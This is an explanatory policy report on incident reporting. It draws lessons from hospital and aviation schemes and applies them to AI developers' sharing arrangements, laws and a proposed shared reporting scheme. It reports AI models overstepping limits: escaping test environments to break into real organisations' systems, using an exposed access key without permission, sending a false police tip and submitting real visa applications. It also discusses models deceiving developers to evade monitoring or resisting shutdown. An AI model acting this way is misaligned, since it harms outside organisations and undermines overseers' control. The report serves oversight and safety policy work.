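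*Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) covers 5.9 million reports from acute hospitals in England. Those hospitals sent 66,931 reports between 2003 and 2005, and more than a million in 2013 alone. The national system was new in 2003 and its use spread over the following years, which explains the increase better than a change in safety, since English hospitals can't have become that much more dangerous.

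They also found that reporting rates were higher in hospital organisations where staff said that their employer encouraged reporting (a correlation of 0.26, where 1 would be a perfect match), kept reports confidential (0.17) and told them what had changed as a result (0.20). Rates were lower where staff said that people involved in incidents were punished (−0.18). These correlations are weak, but all are consistent with staff reporting more when they trust their employer.

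Hospitals' reporting rates had almost no correlation (−0.01) with their death rates, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Badly run hospitals may report more because they are more dangerous, and well-run ones because their staff have more trust, which would hide any link between reporting and safety. Alternatively, the reported incidents may have little to do with the deaths. Howell and colleagues advise against using reporting rates to judge a hospital's safety.

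The study's detailed results show no significant link between legal claims and hospitals' overall reporting rates. Hospitals with more claims per bed tended to report more incidents of actual harm. According to the summary, however, hospitals with more reports faced fewer claims, which might seem to show that reporting makes care safer.

Reports are also unreliable for estimating how common a particular failure is. In the inspector general's 2012 study, staff had reported every patient fall but only 1 of 17 catheter injuries. A hospital with 10 falls and 17 catheter injuries might therefore receive 10 reports of falls and 1 of a catheter injury. If it corrected for underreporting by dividing both numbers by the average reporting rate of 0.14, it would estimate 71 falls and 7 catheter injuries. It would then spend its money on preventing falls, although catheter injuries were more common.

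### Has harm fallen?

The studies above didn't compare hospitals with a reporting system to similar hospitals without one. The inspector general couldn't have done so, because all 189 hospitals in the 2012 study had one. Researchers mostly have to look at whether harm fell over time, and there are few clear signs that it did.

According to HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals*, 27% of hospitalised Medicare patients suffered harm in October 2008 and 25% did in October 2018. The US health department issued its rules for patient safety organisations in November 2008, so these dates span almost exactly the first decade of confidential reporting under the 2005 Act. If the system had greatly reduced harm, we might expect a bigger drop.

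But the samples were too small to rule out a useful effect. Each had fewer than 800 patients, so chance alone could easily produce a difference of four percentage points. Researchers would need to review about 7,500 patients in each year to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 27% to 25%. Patients, treatments and the way reviewers recognise harm may also have changed over the decade.

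Classen and colleagues cite a study of ten North Carolina hospitals from 2002 to 2007, where the rate of harm was high and did not change over time despite notable efforts to make care safer. The estimated change was about 1% a year, with a margin of error that included both a modest fall and a modest rise. This result reflects everything the hospitals were doing, and reporting was only a part of that.

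The evidence from England looks similar. *What is the NHS Safety Thermometer?* (2012) found limited evidence of measurable national improvement in the safety of hospital patients over the previous decade, while reporting grew enormously. The exceptions were certain infections, including MRSA. England had set hospitals targets for reducing MRSA and required them to count cases, so it would be wrong to credit incident reports with that improvement. According to the same article, the usual ways of measuring harm are also poor at detecting change.

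Aviation has improved far more. The FAA says the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, and credits a joint government and industry safety team along with new aircraft, regulations and other activities. Airlines were also installing better terrain warning systems during those years. Pilots' reports may have helped the team choose its priorities, but no one has separated their effect from that of the other changes. ASIAS began only near the end of that period, so it can't explain much of the fall. The nuclear industry's improvement since INPO began is just as hard to attribute.

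Supporters can reasonably reply that aviation schemes exist to prevent rare disasters, and that statistics don't record prevented crashes. Preventing one crash could justify many years of ASRS's costs. This is a reason to try reporting, but it isn't evidence that reporting works, because a useless scheme would also have no prevented crashes in its statistics.

### What could a new scheme measure in two years?

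Six AI developers who set up a reporting scheme would have little chance of showing within two years that it had reduced serious harm. If they average four serious incidents a year between them, there is about a 24% chance that they will have two or fewer in a given year even if nothing improves, so an apparent halving of serious harm could be due to luck.

It could measure the earlier steps much sooner.

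| Measure | How to get it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of incidents that reach the scheme | An outside reviewer samples each member's logs and checks which incidents it reported | The reviewer may miss the same incidents as the member's own staff |
| Time from a report to a warning | The receiving body's records | Fast warnings may be vague or wrong |
| Share of reporters who hear what happened next | A short survey of the people who wrote the reports | An automatic thank-you message may count as an answer |
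| Share of members that test their own systems after a warning | A reply from each member, with the test result | A member may run a test too weak to find the flaw |
| Share of affected members that fix the flaw | The same test again after 60 days, with some new variations | A member may block the test example and leave the flaw |
| Failures that recur after a warning | Later reports and the reviewer's samples | Members may stop reporting failures they should have fixed |

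The first measure would need a reasonably large sample. If a reviewer finds 100 incidents and the scheme had received reports of 40, the true share is probably between 30% and 50%. With ten incidents, the range would be too wide to be much use. Separate figures for different kinds of failure would also be useful, as the falls and catheters show.

Feedback belongs in the table because a lack of it can stop people from reporting. *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* found that fear of the consequences discouraged staff from reporting, and that a lack of feedback and learning made this worse.

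The scheme should record how many reports it receives but not set a target for that number. Members could meet a target by submitting trivial incidents, which analysts would then have to read.

A scheme could also run a small experiment to test whether follow-up calls make companies more likely to act on warnings. The receiving body would send every warning to all six companies, since withholding warnings for the sake of research would be wrong, and then telephone three of them, chosen at random each time, to ask what they had done. Twenty warnings over two years would give 120 cases to compare, half of them with a call. That would probably be enough to detect a rise from 50% to 75% in the share of companies that tested their systems, but not a rise from 50% to 55%.

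## What do AI developers share now, and what must they report?

In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about dangers in their most advanced models. According to the Forum, the companies taking part in May 2026 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Setting up such a channel has been part of the Forum's job since it began in July 2023. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers to decide what companies could share and how to protect them legally. It also tried a smaller way to pass information between companies, which United and TWA did not have in 1974. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models, the Forum helped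 notify the researchers at other companies who worked on the same problems.

The agreement covers three kinds of information.

| Category | What it covers | The Forum's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Weaknesses that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended functions | Jailbreaks, tampering with training data |
| Threats | Attempts to get into a model or manipulate it without permission | Suspected attackers and their methods |
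| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause harm on a large scale | Help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous action |

The Forum deliberately kept the list short. It argues that a narrow scope brings together the teams who work on these risks, and that those teams will keep taking part if what they receive is useful.

A member may use the information it receives for nine purposes. It may use it to improve its safeguards, model evaluations, threat detection and monitoring. It may also use it to look for weaknesses in its own systems, plan for incidents, do safety research and write internal safety policies. It may use the information in developing models only to make them safer.

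Suppose a member warns that its new model can plan cyberattacks unusually well. A competitor is allowed to test its own model for the same ability, but not to use the warning to build a better hacking tool. This rule is hard to enforce because the engineers who read the warning can't forget that another developer has built a model with this ability.

The Forum says that its legal and technical arrangements keep the exchange confidential, protect members' intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. It hasn't publicly explained how they work. We don't know, for instance, whether its staff analyse what members send or only pass it on, or whether recipients learn who sent it.

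According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum announced in February 2026 that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. It had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which could come from either a legitimate researcher or someone planning an attack. By May it was claiming concrete improvements in safety and security across its members.

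### What outsiders can't check

The Frontier Model Forum has issued three public updates on the agreement, listed in its *FMF Information Sharing*. None of them gives the number of reports or of contributing members, or describes a safeguard that one company fixed because another warned it. The updates therefore don't show whether the six companies exchange findings every week or whether one of them has supplied nearly everything.

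Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of a jailbreak could help people use it. But the Tech Coalition publishes yearly totals and a few cases from Lantern, even though Lantern's members share information about child abuse. A yearly total for each of the Forum's three categories would reveal very little about any one company.

It is also unclear whether the agreement covers operational incidents, which are failures that happen while a developer is running or testing a system. If a coding agent deleted a customer's files, the weakness that caused the deletion might count as a vulnerability, because the Forum includes weaknesses that affect a model's intended functions. If an agent escaped from a test environment, its developer could share what the escape showed about the model's autonomy as information about a capability of concern.

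But the categories cover weaknesses, attackers and abilities. They don't mention accounts of how an incident unfolded, which safeguards failed or how long staff took to notice. An engineer might share the weakness but not mention that a monitor had been switched off for a week, which other developers could also learn from. As the Forum describes it, the agreement lets members share information but doesn't require them to report any particular incident.

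Developers outside the Forum get none of this directly. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and to explore what it could share with governments.

### SAFE, an exchange for incidents with AI agents

On 4 August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, published a draft for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a newer proposal that deals directly with operational incidents. The proposal prompted Accascina to argue for publishing lessons while keeping reports confidential.

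The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, is collecting comments on the draft. According to its *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other alliance members wrote it. Hugging Face had a direct interest because OpenAI's agents had broken into its systems a few weeks earlier.

Membership would be much broader than the Forum's. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* lists AI developers, companies that deploy models, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. Government agencies could attend as observers but would have no control over the exchange.

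Members would agree to report an incident if an AI system does any of these things:

- gets into or exploits someone else's system without permission
- breaches confidential information
- keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that it has no permission to do so

They would also report certain near misses. For each incident, they would keep the prompts, records of the agent's actions and tool use, and the permissions and credentials it had.

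Under the draft, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." If an agent attacks a real company because it mistakes a real environment for a simulation, the attack is still reportable.

The deadlines below combine the accounts in Axios and Channel Dive.

| Time limit | What the member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify any organisation that the incident affected |
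| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible exposure of their data |
| 4 business days | Send SAFE a confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate |
| 90 days | Give an update on the repair |

This is a form of staged disclosure in which the people in danger are told first. But the member itself must publish a report within about a month, so the arrangement is much less confidential than ASRS. According to Channel Dive, the draft makes publication subject to security, legal and investigative constraints. A cautious legal department could probably cite at least one of these constraints for most incidents.

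SAFE would look for failures that recur across its members and recommend ways to prevent them. The Linux Foundation says it might also publish ready-made tests, rules for detecting attacks, and safe configurations. A company could run one of these tests on its own agents, which is more useful than a general warning.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that existing ways of disclosing software flaws don't fit AI agents, because when an agent uses access it should never have had, there may be no faulty code to patch. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, he expects reports of near misses to be the most valuable, because nobody publishes an account of an agent that tested a boundary and failed.

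SAFE would still not cover some failures, because the three kinds of incident above all concern access or confidential information. If a coding agent has permission to edit a customer's files and deletes them by mistake, its developer might have no duty to report the deletion, since the agent hasn't broken into or leaked anything.

### Is SAFE really like ASRS?

SAFE's supporters compare it to NASA's ASRS. NVIDIA's Justin Boitano told Axios that an agent's harness, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions, is like a flight recorder. If experts could see the harness's records after an accident, they could work out which controls the industry needs.

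ASRS mostly relies on what pilots write. ASIAS, not ASRS, compares written reports with flight recorder data. NASA tells people not to report accidents to ASRS, although the Linux Foundation also describes it as a way to analyse and respond to flight accidents.

This difference matters because SAFE asks for reports of events that may already have harmed someone's system or data, the kind of event for which aviation gives reporters the least protection.

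SAFE offers no legal protection. Axios found no formal safe harbour, and *flight recorders without immunity*, a newsletter from the AI company TinyFish, quotes the draft as stating that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights." TinyFish points out that a lawyer suing a company could demand the evidence it had preserved for SAFE.

A court might be able to obtain some of those records even without SAFE. But SAFE would require members to keep, organize and date them, which would save opposing lawyers a lot of work.

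Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. The alliance is relying on the cybersecurity industry's long-standing habit of exchanging information about attackers. But Lantern and PICS show that it is easier to report someone else's wrongdoing than your own mistake.

Channel Dive noted in August that OpenAI and Anthropic had also not joined the alliance, although models from both had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations. Amazon belongs to both the alliance and the Forum, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data*, so SAFE could draw on the experience of at least one Forum member.

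The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* lists SAFE as a current request for comments, not a finished set of rules.

### Flaws that outside researchers find

Both arrangements depend mainly on companies. An independent researcher who discovers a jailbreak has a different problem, because it may work on a dozen companies' models and each company has its own reporting form.

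*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. It also finds that even experienced researchers often don't know where to send a report. Many jailbreaks end up on social media instead, where attackers can read them as soon as developers can.

Their answer is FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool that they released on 1 July 2026 after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. A report goes through it roughly like this:

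1. The researcher answers a few questions about what happened. They don't have to decide whether it was a flaw or an incident.
2. FLARE-AI shows only the questions that apply. Six fields are compulsory, and there can be up to 30 optional ones.
3. It suggests recipients based on the answers. These can include developers, security bodies such as CERT, and public incident databases.
4. The researcher chooses among the recipients, and every one of them gets the same report in a format that computers can read.

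FLARE-AI is a demonstration, and at its release it delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. In other cases, researchers get a finished report and a list of places to send it themselves. Anthropic and Google were among the developers that advised on the design, but that doesn't commit them to accepting reports.

The tool does not accept child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to possess. A question at the start screens for it, and the tool directs the person to the proper authorities.

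Zhu and colleagues justify sending a report so widely by arguing that an attack on one system will likely succeed on another, but they don't say how often. Reporting a jailbreak to twelve developers is well worth it if it works on ten of their models. If it works on only one, eleven companies have to test something that doesn't affect them, and each extra recipient could leak it. A researcher would also need to wait until the developers had fixed the flaw before sending the report to public databases.

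FLARE-AI's reports don't need the developer's permission, so they can reveal flaws that the developer has missed or would rather not discuss. But outsiders can't see the developer's logs and usually can't report what happens inside a company before it releases a model.

### OpenAI's public reports

OpenAI has chosen to publish some of its incidents. On 16 September 2026 it announced a framework for disclosing cases of misalignment, in which a model behaves in ways its developer didn't intend. Its researchers report these cases to senior safety and alignment staff, who decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

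OpenAI used to collect several cases before publishing. It now intends to publish faster, even if it hasn't finished fixing the behaviour, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. One reason is that other developers may encounter the same problem when their systems reach similar capabilities.

The first six cases show why the speed of disclosure needed attention. In one, a model looking up earnings figures used someone's exposed access key without permission. OpenAI discovered this on 25 May and published it almost four months later.

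Public reports can reach developers who don't belong to a reporting scheme. They also let outsiders judge OpenAI's explanation, which outsiders can't do with anything shared through the Forum. But OpenAI decides which cases to publish and what to leave out, and it knows that customers and journalists will read the reports. OpenAI says there are no explicit industry-wide standards for these disclosures, and it plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators.

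### What the law requires

The laws on reporting AI incidents are new, and the main ones apply only to developers of the most powerful models. The European Union's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models that it considers a systemic risk, and a code of practice sets out one way to comply. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

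| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident, such as a death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
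| EU code of practice, for companies that signed it | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | First report within 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | The same | The same |
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or for the 24-hour notice a suitable authority such as the police | Exempt from the state's public-records law. Anonymised yearly summaries begin in 2027 |
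| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | At least trade secrets are exempt from the state's public-records law |

Signing the code is optional, and Meta declined in 2025, but the duty in Article 55 also applies to developers that haven't signed. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring.

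California counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents. The first two are unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and a developer's loss of control of a model, but each counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. The fourth, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

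Most of the failures developers could learn from fall below California's reporting threshold. Developers probably don't have to report a jailbreak that their own testers find, or an agent that leaves its test environment and hurts nobody, unless the agent also deceived them in a way that pointed to a much greater danger. For now the law mostly leaves near misses and early warnings to voluntary channels, as the Frontier Model Forum prefers.

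A serious incident can trigger several reporting deadlines. Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 a developer discovers that its agent has got out of control, permanently damaged part of a European power network and injured several people. If the developer has signed the EU code, its first report under the code is due by Wednesday. Its New York report is due by Thursday if it reaches its conclusion at once. If SAFE were running and the developer belonged to it, a report to SAFE would be due on Friday. The California report would be due by 16 March.

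The developer is unlikely to know the cause by Wednesday. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a short deadline produces unreliable reports if the form is designed for companies that have already found the root cause. The EU code handles this fairly well because the first report can be brief. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

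None of these deadlines helps if the company is slow to notice an incident. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that a model Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to Philadelphia's police in July, and that Anthropic detected this only in late September. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery would not have shortened that two-month delay.

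### A federal demand without a federal law

The US government has started to demand incident reports from AI developers without a statute on AI incidents. In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, told developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and to remedy any harm. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* reports that the task force called this a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, and that no details were given on how compliance would be checked or what the penalty would be.

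Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, said later that month that it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force has 120 days to make its recommendations, so they are due around the start of February 2027 if the count began when President Trump set it up on 4 October. Hoefer says a senior defence official is designing the process companies would use to report.

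A company that ignored the demand would take a political risk, whatever its legal position. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated."

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency have also published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. Their guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not anyone outside the company was affected. Hoefer gives the example of a model that was meant to fill in a practice form but submitted real visa applications.

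This definition is broader than California's because it requires neither injury nor deception. It also has a separate category for near misses. But an event isn't primarily a control incident if an attacker directed the agent's actions, so the definition would exclude the agent that sends passwords to a stranger because of hidden text on a web page. The task force's wider demand also covers hacks and jailbreaks.

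The agencies ask developers to keep logs that nobody can alter without detection, reconstruct what the agent did, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting the system. Developers can share incidents and near misses with all three agencies. Hoefer points out that a report this candid would also show a plaintiff or prosecutor what the company knew and when.

The task force may be trying to reduce that fear. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, by Emergent, a company that sells software tools, describes the task force as urging agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. A developer should see the official wording before relying on this. Even if regulators were lenient, customers could still sue.

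Several proposals would turn reporting into a federal duty:

- The AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers of certain models seven days to report to the Commerce Department, with fines of up to $2 million, according to InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026). It would cover attempts by a model to evade control or resist being shut down.
- The FRONTIER Act is under revision in the House. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and override only those state laws that are weaker.
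- Anthropic has drafted a bill under which large developers would report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department. It would override some state laws on incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

None of these was law at the start of December 2026. Over the summer, 11 AI bills cleared House committees, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts pressure for rules on frontier models, but says their scope and timing are uncertain because the president is from the other party.

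### When voluntary and compulsory reporting meet

The Frontier Model Forum worries that a sharing scheme could create duties to report, and so discourage sharing.

This could happen without anyone intending it. Suppose one developer tells the others that its agent used a fault in a popular testing tool to get onto the internet. A second developer searches its own logs and finds that its agent did the same thing a month ago, then broke into a hospital's computers. Before the search, the second developer had no reporting deadline because it didn't know about the break-in. Now it may have five days to report under the EU code, and officials will want to know why it took a month to notice. A lawyer who cared only about the company's legal risk might have advised against searching.

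That would be terrible for the hospital, so the law shouldn't exempt companies from reporting whatever they learn through a scheme. A narrower protection would be enough for most purposes. The law could still require the developer to report the break-in, but stop regulators from using the warning, or the fact that the developer acted on it, as evidence that the developer was careless.

SAFE would let government agencies observe its meetings, and members might hesitate to describe a failure they only partly understand in front of an official who could open an investigation. Airline employees accept an FAA inspector on their ASAP committee because they know in advance what the FAA will do with an accepted report, but SAFE's draft includes no comparable promise to members.

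The opposite worry is that companies will use a voluntary channel to avoid mandatory reporting. A developer might classify a serious incident as a near miss, report it confidentially to a friendly industry body, and not tell the regulator. If the incident later became public, the developer could cite that report as proof that it had acted responsibly.

This is still speculation for AI developers, but examples from other industries are a reason to take it seriously. Carmakers denied that faults were related to safety when the rules were unclear. Russia reported some chemical seizures through PICS after leaving them off its compulsory form. It may have had innocent reasons, but the compulsory record was incomplete.

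Some of the legal thresholds are open to this sort of argument. A developer in California has to judge whether a model's deception showed a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe, and reasonable engineers could disagree about that. The developer makes the first judgement alone and has an interest in the answer.

The Linux Foundation says that SAFE would respect members' existing legal obligations, so a report to SAFE wouldn't replace one to a regulator. But a skipped report to the regulator would be hard to detect, because the regulator can't compare the two sets of reports if those sent to SAFE are confidential. The staff who receive the confidential reports might well notice that an event looked serious enough to report to a regulator, since they would have the details and the member's name. If they told the regulator, they would break the promise of confidentiality that had led the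 member to report to them. They could instead tell the member in writing, so that its managers could not later claim that nobody had raised the question.

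## How could AI developers build a shared scheme?

During security tests in 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the computers of real organisations. Irregular, a Tel Aviv contractor, had provided all the test environments. The developers found out in late July, and the public learned of the break-ins through four announcements over seven weeks. A shared scheme ought to connect cases like these, so they are a good test of any design.

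### Who should receive the reports?

The receiving body could be an industry association, a neutral non-profit or a government agency that can't punish anyone.

| | Industry association | Neutral non-profit | Non-enforcing agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Frontier Model Forum | MITRE, which handles the airlines' data for ASIAS | NASA for ASRS |
| Trust | Members already know the staff | It sells no competing product and can't fine anyone | It can't fine anyone, but other agencies may want its files |
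| Independence | Weak, because members govern it | Depends on the board and on who pays | Independent of companies, but not of politicians |
| Legal power | Contracts with members | Contracts with members | Whatever Congress grants, which could include protection for reports |
| Funding | Members' fees | Fees, grants or a government contract | Public money, which Congress can cut |

An association could start soonest, because all four developers in the 2026 cases already belong to the Frontier Model Forum and its information-sharing agreement. But a report may embarrass the same companies that govern the association. Accascina, writing in CircleID, sees a similar weakness in SAFE. ASRS reports go to a public body with no commercial interest, and SAFE's draft includes no such body.

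He compares SAFE with ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names. ICANN grew out of a 1998 US government plan in which the private sector took the lead, and he thinks it did not gain international legitimacy until 2016. He would let bodies such as the OECD help define incident categories and spread the lessons, but not see confidential reports.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has published a plan for a government reporting hub. The plan, *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), would put the hub at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which isn't a regulator. Companies, researchers and the public could all submit reports. Companies that let other contributors see a redacted version of their reports could get earlier or fuller access to the hub's data. The plan would cost an estimated $10–25 million a year.

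The hub's weak point is how its staff could share reports. They could tell the leaders of several departments about credible threats, and might share incidents with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, both of which take companies to court. Croxton and colleagues want steps to minimise retribution against organisations that report voluntarily, but NASA promises pilots much firmer protection.

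Robusto's memo for Americans for Responsible Innovation describes almost the same hub as the earlier plan, which he co-wrote, so the two documents aren't independent support for the idea. The memo makes a good case for creating the hub by law, which would give reporters more confidence that it would last. But the 2015 cybersecurity Act has expired twice, so Congress would need to leave out an expiry date.

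In a broader proposal from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Dixon and Frase argue that compulsory, voluntary and public reporting each have limits when used alone. They want the government to set minimum standards for all three, so that the data are comparable, and to create an independent agency to investigate significant incidents. A scheme among developers can't replace this, but it could supply the voluntary part. Using standard fields from the start would save trouble later.

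For a scheme limited to developers and those who test their models, a neutral non-profit is probably the best choice. It could begin without a new law, and ASIAS shows that competitors will give such a body records of their own failures. The FAA pays for ASIAS, but an AI scheme would probably have to rely on members' fees at first. Eight staff at $300,000 each, including overheads, would cost $2.4 million a year, or $200,000 for each of 12 members. The non-profit should set the fees by formula and collect them two years ahead, so that a large member can't threaten to cut its budget over an unwelcome warning. Most of the board should have no tie to any member.

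A non-profit can't offer legal protection by itself. Members could promise in a contract not to use each other's reports in court, but the contract wouldn't bind customers or regulators. If Congress later protected AI incident reports, it could let an agency approve non-profits to receive them, much as the health department lists patient safety organisations.

### Members and reportable events

By late July, Irregular knew about all four developers' cases. A scheme with only developers as members would have left out the one organisation that could see the whole problem. Contractors and government institutes that test models should therefore be members too.

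Other industries often have separate channels for different kinds of reporter. Wei and Heim note that the FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for aviation employees, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency has three systems for three kinds of nuclear facility. An AI scheme would be too small for separate channels, but it could have one database with separate forms for developers, contractors and individual employees.

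On joining, each member would give the receiving body a confidential list of its testing contractors, cloud hosts and main software tools. It would also release its contractors from any secrecy clause that stops them from reporting. Members would then agree to report these events:

- A model reaches a system, account or data without permission, whether or not it does damage and whatever it believed about its surroundings.
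- A model causes harm while acting within its permissions, for example by deleting a customer's files.
- A near miss occurs that only luck or the last working safeguard prevented from becoming worse.
- A member finds a flaw that other members may share, for instance in a common tool.
- Something else happens that surprises the staff and might matter to others.

The federal hub would accept much more, including cases of discrimination. A narrower list suits a small staff, and the last item allows for unforeseen failures.

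### A model form

Croxton and colleagues recommend a form that accepts as much information as possible but requires very little. In this scheme, the first report has ten fields, and "don't know" is an acceptable answer to any of them except the company's name. The member sends this report within two days of confirming the event and completes the other fields within 30 days.

The examples in the table come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its public statement of 30 July.

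| Field | Report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Company, contact and deputy | First | Anthropic |
| Incident, near miss, flaw or not sure | First | Three incidents |
| Date of the event | First | The earliest were in April |
| Date of detection, and how | First | 24 July, from a search of old test records |
| Whether it is still happening | First | No. Anthropic had stopped all cyber evaluations on 23 July |
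| What happened, in three sentences | First | Models reached the internet during tests and got into real organisations' systems |
| Testing, internal use or public use | First | Testing |
| Contractor, supplier or tool involved | First | Irregular |
| Outsiders affected, and when the company told them | First | Three organisations. Anthropic sent notices on 27 July and had reached two by 30 July |
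| Who else may have the problem | First | Other developers, whom Anthropic urged to check their own tests |
| Model and version | Full | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model |
| What the developer intended the model to have access to, and what it had | Full | No internet access intended, but access available |
| Safeguards and monitors on or off | Full | Usual misuse filters and monitoring off, safety training in place |
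| Configuration and run numbers | Full | Not public |
| Exposure, and how the company searched it | Full | 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet |
| Number of events, and what counts as one | Full | Three incidents in six runs |
| Other details for linking, such as addresses and accounts | Full | Not public |
| Accident or deliberate misuse | Full | Accident |
| Cause, and explanations not yet ruled out | Full | A misunderstanding with the contractor about internet access |
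| Reports to regulators | Full | Not public |
| Repair, person responsible, deadline and a test that it works | Full | More monitoring and stricter checks on contractors, without deadlines |

Only the receiving body would see the completed form. Software could fill in some fields, such as the model version and run numbers, which fits Dixon and Frase's advice to explore automatic data collection.

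The form includes several dates because outsiders had to ask for them in 2026. In August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter asking Meta when and how it detected its model's activity, when it spoke to the contractor and when it told the affected organisations. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had said it would issue a full retrospective after investigating. A two-day report could have included those dates while the investigation continued.

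SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* raises the question of whether a contractor that discovers months later that it set up a test wrongly can tell each client which runs were affected. The configuration field helps with this, because without a record of the configuration, a developer has to search everything.

The scheme also needs a rule for what counts as one event. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its account of 14 August, describes its customers' disclosures as one underlying issue from a single test scenario rather than materially separate incidents. But Anthropic's three incidents each involved a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". The receiving body should number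 each event separately and link those with a common cause, so that a contractor can't count four developers' failures as one.

Poor records can also make one event look like two. The OECD's public monitor has two entries for Meta's case. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) mentions modifications to the other company's system, but OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) states that no damage occurred. Anyone who counted entries would get the wrong total and might think one of the events was harmless.

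### From a report to a warning

An analyst would read each first report on the day it arrived, including weekends, and put it in one of three groups. If people outside the member company were still in danger, the analyst would call the company at once and check that it had told those people. If other members might have the same problem, the scheme would warn them within a day. Everything else would go into a monthly summary.

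A warning should describe the effect to look for as well as the suspected cause, because another developer may have the same failure for a different reason. Every member would then have five working days to answer "affected", "not affected" or "still checking". The receiving body would tell the reporter how many members were affected and what those members changed.

All members should get urgent warnings, but those that refuse to share redacted reports could lose access to the detailed analyses. This would apply Croxton and colleagues' idea of rewarding contributors with better access, without withholding urgent warnings from anyone.

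An auditor would check each member's logs once a year. The auditor should use software to search all the records for something specific, such as connections to outside addresses, and read the matches. Anthropic identified all three incidents the day after it began its review. A random sample could easily miss failures this rare. Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs led to a break-in, so an auditor who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of them, and would have needed to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance.

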